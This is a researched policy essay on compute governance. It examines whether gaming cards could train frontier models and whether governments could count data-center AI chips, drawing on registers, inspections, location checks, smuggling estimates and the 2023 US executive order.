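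A license would not stop a criminal or a foreign army from using gaming cards. By NVIDIA's specifications, an H100 data-center chip performs about four times as many 16-bit operations per watt as an RTX 4090 gaming card, but gaming cards are much cheaper. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the RTX 3090 gaming card at $1,300 and 70 trillion operations per second, and the A100 data-center chip at $19,000 and 310 trillion. At those prices, a dollar spent on the gaming card bought about three times as much arithmetic. If arithmetic were all that mattered, some large developers would surely have looked for a way around the license.

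### Why the chips keep exchanging data

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to divide a training run among chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples, and the groups average their results before the next update. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its output to the chip that holds the next ones. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplication inside a single layer among several chips, which must then exchange results at every layer.

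Large developers combine these methods. Meta used all three, plus a fourth, to train the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Usually, every chip must finish the current update before any chip can start the next. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, this synchronization can happen several times a second.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and the computer stores each in two bytes. One full exchange then moves 140 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek's V3 model took about 235,000 updates to train, which gives a realistic number of exchanges:

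| Link | Speed | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between H100s | 900 GB/s | 0.16 seconds | 10 hours |
| Between RTX 4090s | 64 GB/s | 2.2 seconds | 6 days |
| Home internet line | 100 Mbit/s | 3.1 hours | 83 years |

Both chip speeds combine the two directions, so a one-way transfer would take about twice as long, but the ratio between the speeds stays the same.

A developer could tolerate six days of waiting in a three-month run. The gap between 900 and 64 gigabytes per second is a serious handicap for data parallelism but doesn't rule it out. The gap matters more for tensor parallelism, where chips exchange data far more often, but developers have found ways to manage with slower links. Avraham and colleagues point out that the 900 figure applies only to H100s in the same server, and that the speed between servers falls to tens of gigabytes per second. DeepSeek, whose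 chips had slower links than usual, trained V3 without tensor parallelism.

A company that filled a building with RTX 4090s and good network equipment could thus probably have trained a large model in 2023, at some extra cost. But that building would have been a data center, with power use and deliveries that a monitor could look for. A training run spread over thousands of homes would be harder to monitor, but in 2023 home internet connections were far too slow for this with ordinary training methods.

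### How many gaming cards a frontier run would take

Rearranging the formula for the size of a training run gives the number of cards:

N = C / (a × u × T)

where

- C is the size of the run in FLOP;
- a is the speed of one card in FLOP/s;
- u is the share of that speed that the card achieves in practice;
- T is the length of the run in seconds.

NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second when it keeps the running sums at 32 bits. The best evidence for u, the share of peak speed that goes to useful work, comes from Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion weights. Avraham and colleagues trained it over the internet in 2026, mostly on contributors' consumer GPUs. The pooled hardware processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the hardware did 8.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s of useful work. By the paper's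 figures, its peak speed was about 4.05 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which makes u about 22%.

One RTX 4090 performs 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP in 100 days at that rate. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. The table compares RTX 4090s at 22% of full speed with H100s at 40%, and counts only the chips' own power use.

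| | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090s for 100 days | 64,000 | 1.6 million |
| Their power draw | 29 megawatts | 720 megawatts |
| H100s for 100 days | 5,900 | 146,000 |
| Their power draw | 4 megawatts | 100 megawatts |

Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*). If all of them had been RTX 4090s, they could have performed about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is more than four times the compute used to train GPT-4 but less than a fifth of that used to train Grok 4.

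The real numbers would be higher, because methods that reduce the traffic between machines make training less effective, and the loss grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one group of chips to eight was like losing a third of the computation. It extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a data center to reach the same quality. On that basis, a GPT-4 run could take almost 400,000 cards. Nobody has tested the extrapolation, and a network with many cards in each group would lose less.

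### Training over slow links

Shavit knew of two papers, from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that large-scale training on chips with slow links might be possible, though with substantial cost and speed penalties. The earlier one, by Binhang Yuan and colleagues, covered training on mixed and scattered hardware. In the later one, Max Ryabinin and colleagues divided a model's layers among cheap rented machines with T4s, a small data-center GPU. They also noticed that slow links hold back training less as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between layers but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

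A larger advance came at the end of 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. Epoch AI reports that the groups could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the 70-billion-weight example, exchanging every 500 steps would reduce the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470, and the total transfer time over the home line from 83 years to about two months.

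Developers can also compress what they send, which has helped make bandwidth less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each group send only the largest changes to the weights, at two bits per number, and carry the rest over to later messages. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller, so the three-hour exchange would take about 77 seconds. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds for a model of nearly the same size. An exchange followed every 20 minutes of computing, so their chips were working about 94.5% of the time.

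These are some of the main runs over the internet, with sizes calculated at six operations per weight per token:

| Run | Year | Weights | FLOP | Fraction of GPT-4's compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/350 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/44 | About 17 groups at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
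| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/800 | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both ran on data-center chips, the first on H100s and the second on B200s, a successor to the H100. Anyone with a suitable server could join the Covenant run, but few people have such a server at home. News that volunteers have trained a large model over the internet is therefore easy to misread as showing that home computers are enough.

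Lidin and colleagues needed such servers because their method requires every group of chips to hold the entire model in memory. Training usually takes around 16 bytes per weight, including everything the computer stores for the next update, so 72 billion weights need about 1.15 terabytes. Eight B200s can hold that much, while a group of RTX 4090s, with 24 gigabytes each, would need at least 48 cards and fast links between them.

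Avraham and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the layers of Pluralis-8B into seven stages, so that each contributor's card held only one stage. This created heavy traffic between stages, because every small batch of text produced 671 megabits of data at each boundary, which would take more than three seconds to send on a 200 Mbit/s line. They designed the model so that this data always lay in a small part of the space it could occupy, which meant a machine had to send only about a hundredth as much. Cards holding the same stage occasionally compared a small random sample of their weights in the background, instead of stopping to average all of them.

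The system also had to keep running when people switched off their computers. Over 40 days, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, with a departure about every 95 minutes. A departure would have stopped all the other machines in an ordinary run, but this software sent the work to another card with the same stage. The model's quality stayed close to that of a reference run in a data center.

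The engineering is impressive, but the training run used little computation. Avraham and colleagues report that the network was 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster. At that efficiency, about 26 H100s in one room would have trained the model just as fast, which is not many more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep. The run used about a twelfth as much computation as GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020.

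This could change as decentralized training grows. Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. If runs on consumer cards alone also grew about 20-fold a year, they would match the size of GPT-4's training run in the second half of 2028. Epoch doubts that decentralized runs, on consumer cards or otherwise, will catch up with the frontier this decade, because enough hardware would be hard to assemble rather than because of any technical limit.

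Epoch's estimate of how large a volunteer network could get is probably too high. It multiplies Folding@home's peak speed by 100 days to get about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of GPT-4's training run. This assumes that every chip works at full speed all the time. At the 22% of full speed that Pluralis-8B achieved, the total would be less than a quarter as much. Kryś and colleagues also warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into AI training compute, since training is a very different kind of work.

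Paying contributors might attract more hardware than relying on volunteers. Lidin and colleagues rewarded their contributors through a blockchain, and Epoch points out that the machines behind Bitcoin, which pays its participants, are worth about $30 billion. The same sum would buy enough AI hardware for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But people who hope to be paid for computing have good reason to buy the most efficient chips, and for training those are data-center chips.

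A large public network would be hard to hide. Pluralis-8B had an open dashboard, a server that admitted each machine, and a record of which machines were present at any time. A regulator could ask the organizers for that record instead of tracking everyone who owns a graphics card. Kryś and colleagues worry about later designs in which the machines coordinate among themselves and nobody can switch the training run off. No such system existed when they wrote in 2025, though some developers say they want one.

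### Scattered data centers

Large companies also train across several sites, but they do so because they struggle to find enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training, because one company controls it, and keep "decentralised" for runs that pool a community's machines. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data center. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run that would use ten gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

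These sites contain data-center chips. A registry would list them, and Shavit says his inspections would still work if an owner spread a run over several cloud companies. But splitting a run makes it harder to recognize from outside. It also weakens Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud customers, because slow connections now do less to prevent a developer from dividing a project among providers. INTELLECT-1's machines communicated about once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues think that a developer could lengthen these gaps to hide the pattern, and that work on detecting this is advancing too slowly.

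### What a few cards can train

One or two gaming cards are enough to train a small model. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long university researchers would need to reproduce Pythia-1B, a language model from 2023 with a billion weights. Two RTX 3090s, in a computer costing about $4,000, would take 108 days. Four H100s, in a machine costing about $130,000, would take 8 days. They calculated these times by timing a few training steps and multiplying by the number of steps in the full run. Crashes and power cuts could interrupt a real run.

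Pythia-1B took roughly a ten-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, and the method does not extend far beyond it. The same study gives these times, in days, for eight cards of each type:

| Model | Eight RTX 3090s | Eight H100s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 177 | 15 | 12 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 1,250 | 32 | 39 |

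The ratio rises with model size, probably because the gaming cards run out of memory. Part of the model must then stay on other cards or in the computer's main memory, and fetching it takes time. With only two RTX 3090s, the largest of these models would take almost 20 years to train.

Training a model for a narrower task takes less compute. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes a text-to-image model that a team at a Madrid university trained from scratch on one RTX 4090 in 161 hours, for about $53. The drone models that worried Shavit are similarly narrow.

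### Running a model at home

Consumer cards look much more capable when they only have to run a model that somebody else has trained. The main requirement is that the weights fit in the card's memory. At four bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, half the memory of an RTX 5090. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that this card can read its memory at up to 1.8 terabytes per second and calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. The card has to read all the weights once for each token, so it could produce at most about 110 tokens a second for one user, far faster than anyone reads. The study lists the RTX 5090 at $2,000, compared with more than $25,000 for an H100, and any electronics shop can sell the consumer card.

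Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one such card with the best models of any size, and found that the home user was only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. For example, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52 on an index that combines several tests. Less than eight months later, the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights that scored 53. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 was still slightly ahead, with 75% against 71%.

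Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The lag may also have changed since then. Epoch more recently found that the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, but that comparison includes models far too large to run on a gaming card.

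Alibaba presumably did not train its model on gaming cards. A chip registry could therefore have covered the chips used for training, though not the millions of computers that can now run the model.

### Changing a finished model

People can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, sometimes with very little computing. One way is distillation, in which a model learns from another model. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B answered 47% of the difficult science questions correctly in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version that had learned from its R1 model, and that version answered 62%.

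Researchers at Stanford and other institutions got a similar improvement, to about 60%, with s1-32B. They started from the same Qwen model, collected a thousand worked examples and finished the training in under half an hour on 16 H100s. But the result depended on two expensive models that already existed, the one they started from and the one that wrote the examples.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, suits scattered hardware better than ordinary training does. Most of the work is generating attempts. Epoch AI explains that a machine can do this with a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so slow delivery of new weights does not delay it. The machine sends back mostly text. For INTELLECT-2, in 2025, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve a model with 32 billion weights, and the machines that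 generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights.

Kryś and colleagues cite an evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though they do not know whether the scattered hardware was the cause. Prime Intellect did its next, larger training run in a conventional data center. Still, if developers devote more of their computing to reinforcement learning, gaming cards could do a growing share of the work on models small enough to fit in their memory.

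### How long a threshold lasts

The number of cards in the earlier table would shrink every year for a fixed level of ability, because developers find more efficient ways to train. If the computation required falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today drops below a threshold θ after

t = log(C / θ) / log(r) years

Besides the factor of three that Scher and colleagues use, there are estimates of about six, and some as high as 16 to 60. For an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

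| Yearly factor | Drops below 10^25 FLOP | Drops below 10^24 FLOP | Within reach of one RTX 4090 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 11 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 6.7 years |
| 16 | 10 months | 1.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.9 years |

The last column assumes that the card achieves 40% of its speed, or about 6 × 10^20 FLOP in total. It ignores memory limits, which would probably stop the attempt much sooner.

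The higher rates cannot have held for long. If the compute needed to train a model like GPT-4 had fallen 60-fold every year since March 2023, one RTX 4090 could now train an equivalent model from scratch in about two days. At 16-fold, it would take about seven months. Nobody has shown that either is possible. These rates might describe how fast a small developer can catch up using distillation, but the total compute would then still include the large training run that someone else did.

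Prices suggest something in between. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. This is the price of using models rather than training them. Better chips and competition between sellers also lowered it, so better algorithms must account for only part of the fall.

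Small developers may not get the full benefit of any gains in training efficiency. Covenant-72B scored 67% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, about the same as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. If efficiency triples each year, matching Llama 2 in early 2026 should have taken around 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Lidin and colleagues used about ten times that. They mainly wanted to prove that open participation could work, and a team with better data might have done more with the same chips. Consilience 40B, another model trained over the internet, scored 24% in the same comparison, no better than guessing among four answers. The efficiency estimates describe what the best developers can do, and people with a network of gaming cards may be some years behind them.

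### How much gaming cards matter

The case for ignoring consumer hardware was right about who could train frontier models in 2023, and it is still right in 2026. A GPT-4 run would have taken at least 64,000 of the best gaming cards, and in 2023 nobody had a practical method for connecting them across private homes. Such methods now exist, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take 1.6 million cards. Of the runs above that relied mainly on consumer GPUs, the largest was about 19,000 times smaller than Grok 4's.

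The assumption that frontier AI needs data-center chips never held for using models, as Shavit acknowledged at the time. In June 2024, a little over a year after the proposals of spring 2023, Google released Gemma 2 27B, which fits on a gaming card. In Epoch's data, it does slightly better than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the science questions and in users' ratings.

Training a model with abilities that were once at the frontier may not require data-center chips. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen threefold a year since its release, a skilled developer could now do it with about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the efficiency of Pluralis-8B, that would take 1,400 RTX 4090s running for 100 days. A determined group could collect that many cards, but for now it has little reason to, because it could download a better model in an afternoon. It would have more reason if governments stopped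 developers from publishing capable models.

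## Can the chips that matter be counted?

Exempting gaming cards makes sense only if governments can keep track of the remaining chips. Shavit thought they could, because few companies make data-center chips, and counted fewer than two dozen fabs in the world advanced enough to make them. Sastry and colleagues collected figures on this concentration. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made with the most advanced processes, and Samsung had the rest. NVIDIA designed more than 90% of data-center GPUs. Production is much less concentrated for goods under nuclear export controls. According to Sastry and colleagues, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

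Manufacturing was still just as concentrated in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of advanced fabrication, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need. Sastry and colleagues' figure for chip design covers only GPUs, so it leaves out Google's TPUs and makes design look more concentrated than it is. The research firm DIGITIMES forecast that NVIDIA would ship 47% of high-end AI accelerators in 2024 and Google 33%. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA accounts for about half of the AI chips sold but over 66% of the computing capacity in use, with Google's and Amazon's own chips providing much of the rest. The number of Google chips is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Outside China, a monitor would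 still get most of the sales records it needed from about four designers, which is not much harder than getting them from one.

China is building its own supply chain. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, when Chinese buyers legally received roughly a million NVIDIA GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By early 2026, after tighter US controls interrupted NVIDIA's official sales, Huawei had become China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by Epoch's count of rated speed. Muehlhauser had hoped that controls on chipmaking equipment would preserve a unified supply chain, while Sastry and colleagues warned that denying China chips could push it to build a separate one. So far, the warning looks more accurate. A register run by the United States and its allies could not count Huawei's chips unless China took part. For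 now, China's share is modest. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up there, including chips China made itself, compared with 72% in the United States.

### Gaming cards come from the same factories

NVIDIA designs both the H100, a data-center AI chip, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and TSMC makes both. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a page from a business-intelligence company, puts NVIDIA's share at about 85% of data-center AI accelerators and about 92% of discrete GPUs (graphics chips separate from a computer's main processor) in the first half of 2025. On those figures, the supply of gaming cards is slightly more concentrated than the supply of AI chips. Officials could record the serial numbers of both at the factory, so concentration doesn't explain why a government would count only the AI chips.

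AI chips and gaming chips do differ at a later step of production. An AI chip usually combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Joining them takes a special kind of packaging, which most gaming cards don't need. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies for their AI chips, but more than 90% of this packaging capacity. An inspector on TSMC's wafer lines would therefore have to pick out AI chips from phone processors and gaming chips, while nearly everything at the packaging plant would be an AI chip. This makes it practical to count AI chips alone, but it isn't a reason to leave gaming cards uncounted.

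### Few buyers

The stronger reason to think AI chips can be counted is that a few companies buy most of them. In *High-End AI Server Demand from North America's Top Four CSPs*, Kung (2024) forecast that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would account for nearly 64% of that year's demand for high-end AI servers. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-center revenue between 2024 and 2026. Gaming cards, by contrast, sell in the tens of millions each year, mostly one at a time, to people who have never had to report to an export office.

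The small number of AI chips is a weaker reason to think they can be counted, and it is getting weaker. Heim and Konstantin Pilz estimated for Sastry and colleagues' paper that AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, which made counting them look like a small job. Epoch's 12% can't be compared directly with that estimate, because Epoch measures wafers and an AI die takes up several times as much of a wafer as a phone processor. DIGITIMES expected 7.67 million high-end AI accelerators in 2024 alone. Chip Briefing, in *Weekly*, relays a *New York Times* report that the world may have 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as now. If so, factories will probably be making more AI chips than gaming cards each year. A register could still handle that many, because a cloud company can report a hundred thousand chips in one file.

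The largest buyers are also the easiest for a government to find. The other half of NVIDIA's data-center revenue comes from many smaller customers, including young cloud companies, and a register would have to work for them too.

### From the factory to the second owner

A count of wafers at the fab gives only an upper limit on the number of working chips, because some dies on every wafer are faulty and manufacturers don't publish how many. A record of each chip can start once the chip is packaged and has its own identification number. The record would then track the chip from owner to owner, as in Shavit's directory.

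*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such a register for exported chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where those chips were supposed to be. Under the proposal, exporters would send the bureau the data as a condition of their licenses, which the bureau would normally grant. Owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip.

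Every two weeks, the agency would choose chips at random from the register. Their owners would have to mail them at short notice to one of 30 US trade offices around the world. Staff there would check each chip's number, look for tampering and return it within a day or two. If a chip didn't arrive, the agency could investigate its current and past owners, inspect their premises, or block them from buying more.

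The number of chips to check is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where

- n is the number of inspections;
- p is the probability of detection that the agency wants;
- N is the smallest number of missing chips that it wants to notice;
- S is the number of chips on the register.

The reasoning is the same as in Shavit's formula. If 10,000 of a million registered chips are missing, 229 inspections give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. To have that chance every six months, the agency would need about 460 inspections a year. For 10 million chips, CNAS puts the number at about 5,000 a year. Shavit's scheme needed 232,000 for the same number of chips because his inspectors also had to find traces of a particular training run.

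CNAS's register would cover only exports, but most AI chips are in the United States. For all 20.2 million AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the formula gives:

| Missing chips the agency wants to notice | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,300 |
| 1,000 | 93,000 |
| 100 | 930,000 |
| 16 | 5.8 million |

CNAS designed its program for up to 30,000 inspections a year and expected it to cost about $12 million with 5,000 inspections. A register could therefore reveal the loss of a large cluster quite cheaply, but it could not enforce MIRI's limit of 16 H100s this way, because inspectors would have to check more than a quarter of the world's AI chips every year.

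Removing a chip for inspection would rarely disrupt a data center. CNAS estimates that about 5% of NVIDIA's A100 chips fail each year in heavy use, so operators already replace chips about 100 times as often as inspectors would ask for one. But a dishonest owner could falsely report chips as failed. At the same failure rate, owners of 20.2 million chips would report about a million failures a year, and the agency would need proof that those chips had failed.

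Inspections can also fail. Gregory C. Allen, who studies AI policy at a Washington think tank, told Congress that smugglers had deceived inspectors about which machines they were looking at. His account in *Written Testimony* draws on a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information. Scanning the chip itself, as CNAS proposes, should be harder to defeat than having officials read labels on a server.

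A gaming-card register would work the same way up to the first sale. After that, it would depend on millions of people reporting when they sold an old card, and on inspectors asking some of them to take their computers apart. Even for data-center chips, CNAS would consider exempting purchases of eight or fewer, as long as these remained a small part of the market.

### Checking location from a distance

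A chip could also help prove where it is. CNAS (2024) argues that well-designed security features in AI chips could help detect smuggling, and notes that Google already checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Chip-security bills in the US Congress have proposed compulsory location checks.

In principle, the check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 kilometers apart, so a chip registered in Singapore but moved to Shenzhen would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fiber. Measurements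 from several servers would narrow down the location.

An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to reply from another machine. A chip without an outside connection can't reply, so the agency would have to decide whether to treat a missing reply as a warning or send an inspector. Older chips may also lack the necessary hardware. A location check would be less intrusive than Shavit's logging because it reveals nothing about the chip's work, but the government would learn roughly where someone lives if it checked their gaming card.

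### How many chips smugglers have moved

US export controls are a test of what happens when governments restrict AI chips without counting them. In October 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, controlled chips into China that year. It thought a serious effort could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands a year, though its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Allen heard from industry sources that large-scale smuggling was under way by early 2024.

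Later estimates came out near the top of CNAS's range. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares its own estimate with one from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) and one from Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
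|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled in two ways. The first starts from public allegations that chips were diverted from legal sales, which cover about 157,000 chips. Epoch adjusted this figure for false or exaggerated allegations and for undiscovered cases. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (about 40 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips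 that never pass through a dealer. This gives about 700,000.

The two results support each other less than they seem to, because some cases appear in both. The three estimates in the table aren't independent either. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's model of the dealers. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and Epoch considers it possible that none of the company's missing chips reached China.

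Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is rough because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons and smugglers may charge more than the original price. Still, it makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more believable, since Malaysia is only one route.

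Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, but roughly a third of China's. The share missing from a chip register could be smaller, because smugglers are evading a ban on sales, and a buyer who could get the same chips legally by registering them would have much less reason to pay a smuggler. If governments used the register to refuse sales, the incentive to cheat would return.

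The Megaspeed case also suggests that counting can work. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, while NVIDIA's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. A regulator with a register and a right to inspect could have found the same gap without relying on journalists, though the gap alone doesn't show where the other 50,000 went or prove that anyone broke the law.

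### Looking for buildings instead

A government could also look for the data centers. Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and developers often need construction permits and a grid connection before they can install any chips. Power use gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside. A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says a data center as a whole needs roughly twice as much power as its chips. In September 2026, Epoch ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 megawatts, which would be enough power for around 470,000 such chips.

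The same calculation shows why small clusters are hard to find. Ten thousand chips need about 20 megawatts, and a thousand need about 2 megawatts, which is not unusual for a hospital or a factory. Sixteen chips would need about 32 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Each new generation of chips also does more work per watt, so a building that uses too little electricity to stand out can hold more computing power than before.

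Outside researchers can study large sites in China as well as in the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But Horinger is a large commercial project, so a successful estimate there is weak evidence that the same methods would work on a site that a government wanted to hide. Images of a building's exterior don't show whether it contains AI chips or ordinary servers, and they miss chips still in a warehouse.

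Evidence about buildings is most useful together with sales records. Epoch is less certain about Amazon's Trainium chips than about any other type it counts, because analysts publish little about them. The chips known to be in Amazon's large data centers at least provide a minimum for the total. A regulator could also check chip registrations against power use. If a site used much more power than its registered chips could explain, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

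Nobody outside the industry has an exact count. Epoch's chip database covers NVIDIA from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. It leaves out some smaller AI chipmakers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Because companies rarely publish exact sales, Epoch estimates them from revenue, prices and press reports. Most of its 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. An error of that size in NVIDIA's total would be far larger than the 3% of global compute that smugglers may have taken to China. Public data can therefore show roughly how much compute the world has and who owns most of it, but a government would need the companies' own serial numbers to notice ten thousand missing chips.

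### What would remain uncounted

No government began with a complete register, so the first task would be to register the chips already in use. Most of this would be easy, because five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and could submit their inventories. The sales record would help identify many of the remaining owners, unless they had resold their chips without telling anyone.

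Growth would also reduce the share of unregistered chips. Epoch finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total computing power grew at that rate and every new chip were registered, unregistered chips would make up about 16% of the total after two years, even if no chip sold before the register opened were ever added. That would be good enough for a government that wanted to know which companies could train the largest models, but not for Scher and colleagues, who care about the absolute number of hidden chips.

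Many smuggled chips are sold in small lots. Reporters who contacted Chinese dealers heard of orders for 200 or 300 chips, and one dealer described an order for 2,000, so most of the smuggled computing power may never come together in one cluster. But if one buyer gathered 5% of the smuggled computing power in Epoch's central estimate, they would have the equivalent of 33,000 H100s, enough to repeat GPT-4's training run in about 18 days. The data center would need tens of megawatts, so satellites might find it even if no register listed the chips.

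## Did governments accept the narrower scheme?

Shavit objected on ethical grounds to policing home computers. A rule for a few dozen companies may also be easier to pass than one for every gamer. Governments began to test this in October 2023, seven months after the TIME article. Most of the rules they have written since apply only to very large training runs or to chips made for data centers. Several are in force, but others lasted little more than a year or never took effect.

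### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Department of Commerce to collect reports on large models and large clusters. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe the work, explain how they protected the weights, and hand over safety test results (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone who acquired or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and computing power.

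A cluster counted as large if all its machines were in one data center, links of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, and their theoretical top speed reached 10^20 operations per second, the 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The two thresholds are consistent, since the owner of a reportable cluster could complete a reportable training run in a month. However, the order did not specify a number format, so an official who counted 8-bit operations would have put the cluster threshold at about 50,000 chips.

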